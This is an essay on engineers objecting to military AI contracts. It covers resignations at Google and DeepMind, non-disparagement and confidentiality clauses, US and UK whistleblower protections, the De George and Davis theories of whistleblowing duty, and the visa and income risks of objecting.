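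René Mayrhofer, Google's director of Android platform security, titled his farewell letter "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". He objected to the company's retreat on environmental commitments as well as its military ties, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He called the decision to leave "unavoidable" (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, 2026). The letter reached the press in June, and Google kept the contract.

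Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, left Google DeepMind in early October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews, gives his reasons. Kirsch thought Google's oversight of military and classified uses of AI was too weak. He also thought the company seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its models and little knowledge of how the Pentagon deployed them. Outsiders can check this criticism against the reported contract, which supports him on the veto. Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

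Sofia Liguori resigned on 20 October. A senior manager had refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. Breese reports that news articles she posted in internal channels were removed if they contained the word "genocide", because they broke a rule against aggressive language. She stopped work the day after news of the Pentagon agreement in April, and used sick leave and holiday until she resigned. In her farewell letter, quoted by Biddle, she urged colleagues to "stay human".

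Her resignation did not end either contract. But she also revealed that her employment agreement barred her from criticising Google for life, and within weeks the company backed down on that restriction. It could do so without losing much or breaking a promise to any customer.

Alex Turner tried several other ways to object before leaving DeepMind. By his account, he had lunch with Google's chief scientist, wrote to the chief executive and proposed a framework for military work, which nobody evaluated. Senior managers had assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. In a shorter version for Transformer, he says he pointed out to colleagues that the head of DeepMind had announced changes to the company's principles and then said they were unchanged. Turner's account is one-sided, but engineers planning to object from inside can learn from it which approaches have already failed.

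### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement term forbids someone to criticise an employer, even truthfully and without revealing secrets, so an engineer who says "I think this contract is wrong" may break it. An engineer who publishes an unreleased design may break a confidentiality term, which protects information.

Liguori argued that stating facts is not criticism, but she spoke knowing that Google might sue her. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google had already changed its contracts for new staff, and that researchers wanted it to amend the old ones too. According to Steinhorn, the company is now considering this.

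The researchers are right to want this in writing. A later executive could withdraw an announcement more easily than a signed amendment, and the announcement protects only people who have left. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024, when reporters revealed that former staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Its chief executive apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms.

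Some confidentiality terms are partly void. In Britain, no contract can stop a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. American companies may not use contracts to stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the regulator. An engineer who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement should find out which parts a court would enforce before assuming she can say nothing.

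### Reporting to an inspector and leaking to a reporter

American law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report gross waste, a substantial danger to public health or safety, or lawbreaking connected with a contract. A similar law covers contractors for civilian agencies such as ICE. Employees are protected if they report to certain people, including inspectors general, members of Congress and company managers responsible for investigating misconduct, but not if they report only to journalists.

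Civil servants have somewhat more freedom. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to remove marshals from certain overnight flights, and the agency dropped the plan. It dismissed him in 2006, after learning that he was the source. In 2015, nine years after his dismissal, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the information was not classified and no statute had specifically forbidden its release.

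British workers have the strongest protection when they report to their employer or an official regulator. To be protected when going to a newspaper, a worker must reasonably believe that the information is true and must not be acting for personal gain. Normally she must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal must also find that going public was reasonable.

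Both countries mainly protect people who report lawbreaking or danger. If an engineer's company has signed a contract clause that allows any lawful use, the work that troubles her may be legal. In that case she is free to resign and give her opinion, but not to publish the company's documents.

The rules for classified material are far harsher. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about American drone strikes while working for a contractor. The documents indicated that during one five-month operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of those killed were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. American courts do not let defendants in such cases argue that the public needed to know. In Britain, breaking the Official Secrets Act carries up to two years in prison. Members of the intelligence services commit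 an offence if they disclose anything about their work without permission, even if the disclosure does no damage.

People with security clearances have lawful ways to report concerns. In the United States, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In Britain, they can take concerns about surveillance to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

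Officials can reasonably say that no secret service could operate if each employee decided which secrets to publish. Critics point to Thomas Drake, an NSA executive who complained through official channels about waste and illegal surveillance, and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 but later dropped those charges, and he pleaded guilty to a minor offence. A cleared engineer should still try the inspector general first. She should also talk to a lawyer with the necessary clearance, because telling any other lawyer the details could be a crime.

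### When whistleblowing is permitted or required

The philosopher Richard De George thought an employee may blow the whistle if her company's product or policy will seriously harm the public, and if she has told her superior and then tried every other internal channel, up to the board if necessary. In his view, she has a duty to do so only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable outsider, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the needed change and is worth the risk to her.

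Michael Davis objected that this fits the famous cases badly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, gave evidence about the decision after the shuttle had exploded, too late to save its crew. Davis therefore based the duty on complicity. In his view, people must reveal what they know if they voluntarily belong to a legitimate organisation that is doing serious moral wrong, and their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. The duty applies only if they believe this with good reason and are right.

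Suppose an engineer learns that her targeting classifier regularly labels grain stores as arms depots, and that her managers are hiding the test results from the air force. Davis would require her to speak out even if she doubted that anyone would listen. De George would require it only if she had proof and a fair chance of success.

If a payroll clerk at the same company finds the test results, Davis's theory gives her little or no duty to speak because her work barely contributes to the strikes. Yet her silence could lead to just as many deaths. De George's theory handles her case better because it bases her duty on the harm she could prevent. Its weakness is that it requires her to exhaust internal channels first, which could take months while the strikes continue.

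Neither theory requires her to go to a newspaper. If the air force does not know about the errors, telling its inspector general would be safer for her and more likely to stop the strikes quickly.

### Who can afford to object

An engineer who resigns or is fired over her objections may face a few difficult months, but if her visa depends on the job, she may lose her home. A worker on an American H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. The Home Office usually gives sponsored workers in Britain about 60 days too. An engineer who needs five months to find another job would miss the deadline by about three months, and her partner and children may have to leave with her. In the United States, a family can also lose the health insurance it gets through an employer.

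Mayrhofer had a tenured post at an Austrian university, according to AskFuzz's *Google director quits over military AI contract*. That doesn't weaken his reasons for resigning, but it makes his resignation a poor standard for judging a junior colleague who stayed. Liguori took a larger risk, because Liguori had a baby at home and could have been sued by one of the world's richest companies.

An engineer who depends on her job for income or a visa can still ask for a transfer, join a union or report lawbreaking to an inspector. If her visa is tied to the job, it is safer to get immigration advice before doing anything that might get her fired, and to look for another sponsor before resigning. Colleagues with citizenship and savings can reduce her risk by signing a letter by name and letting her sign anonymously.
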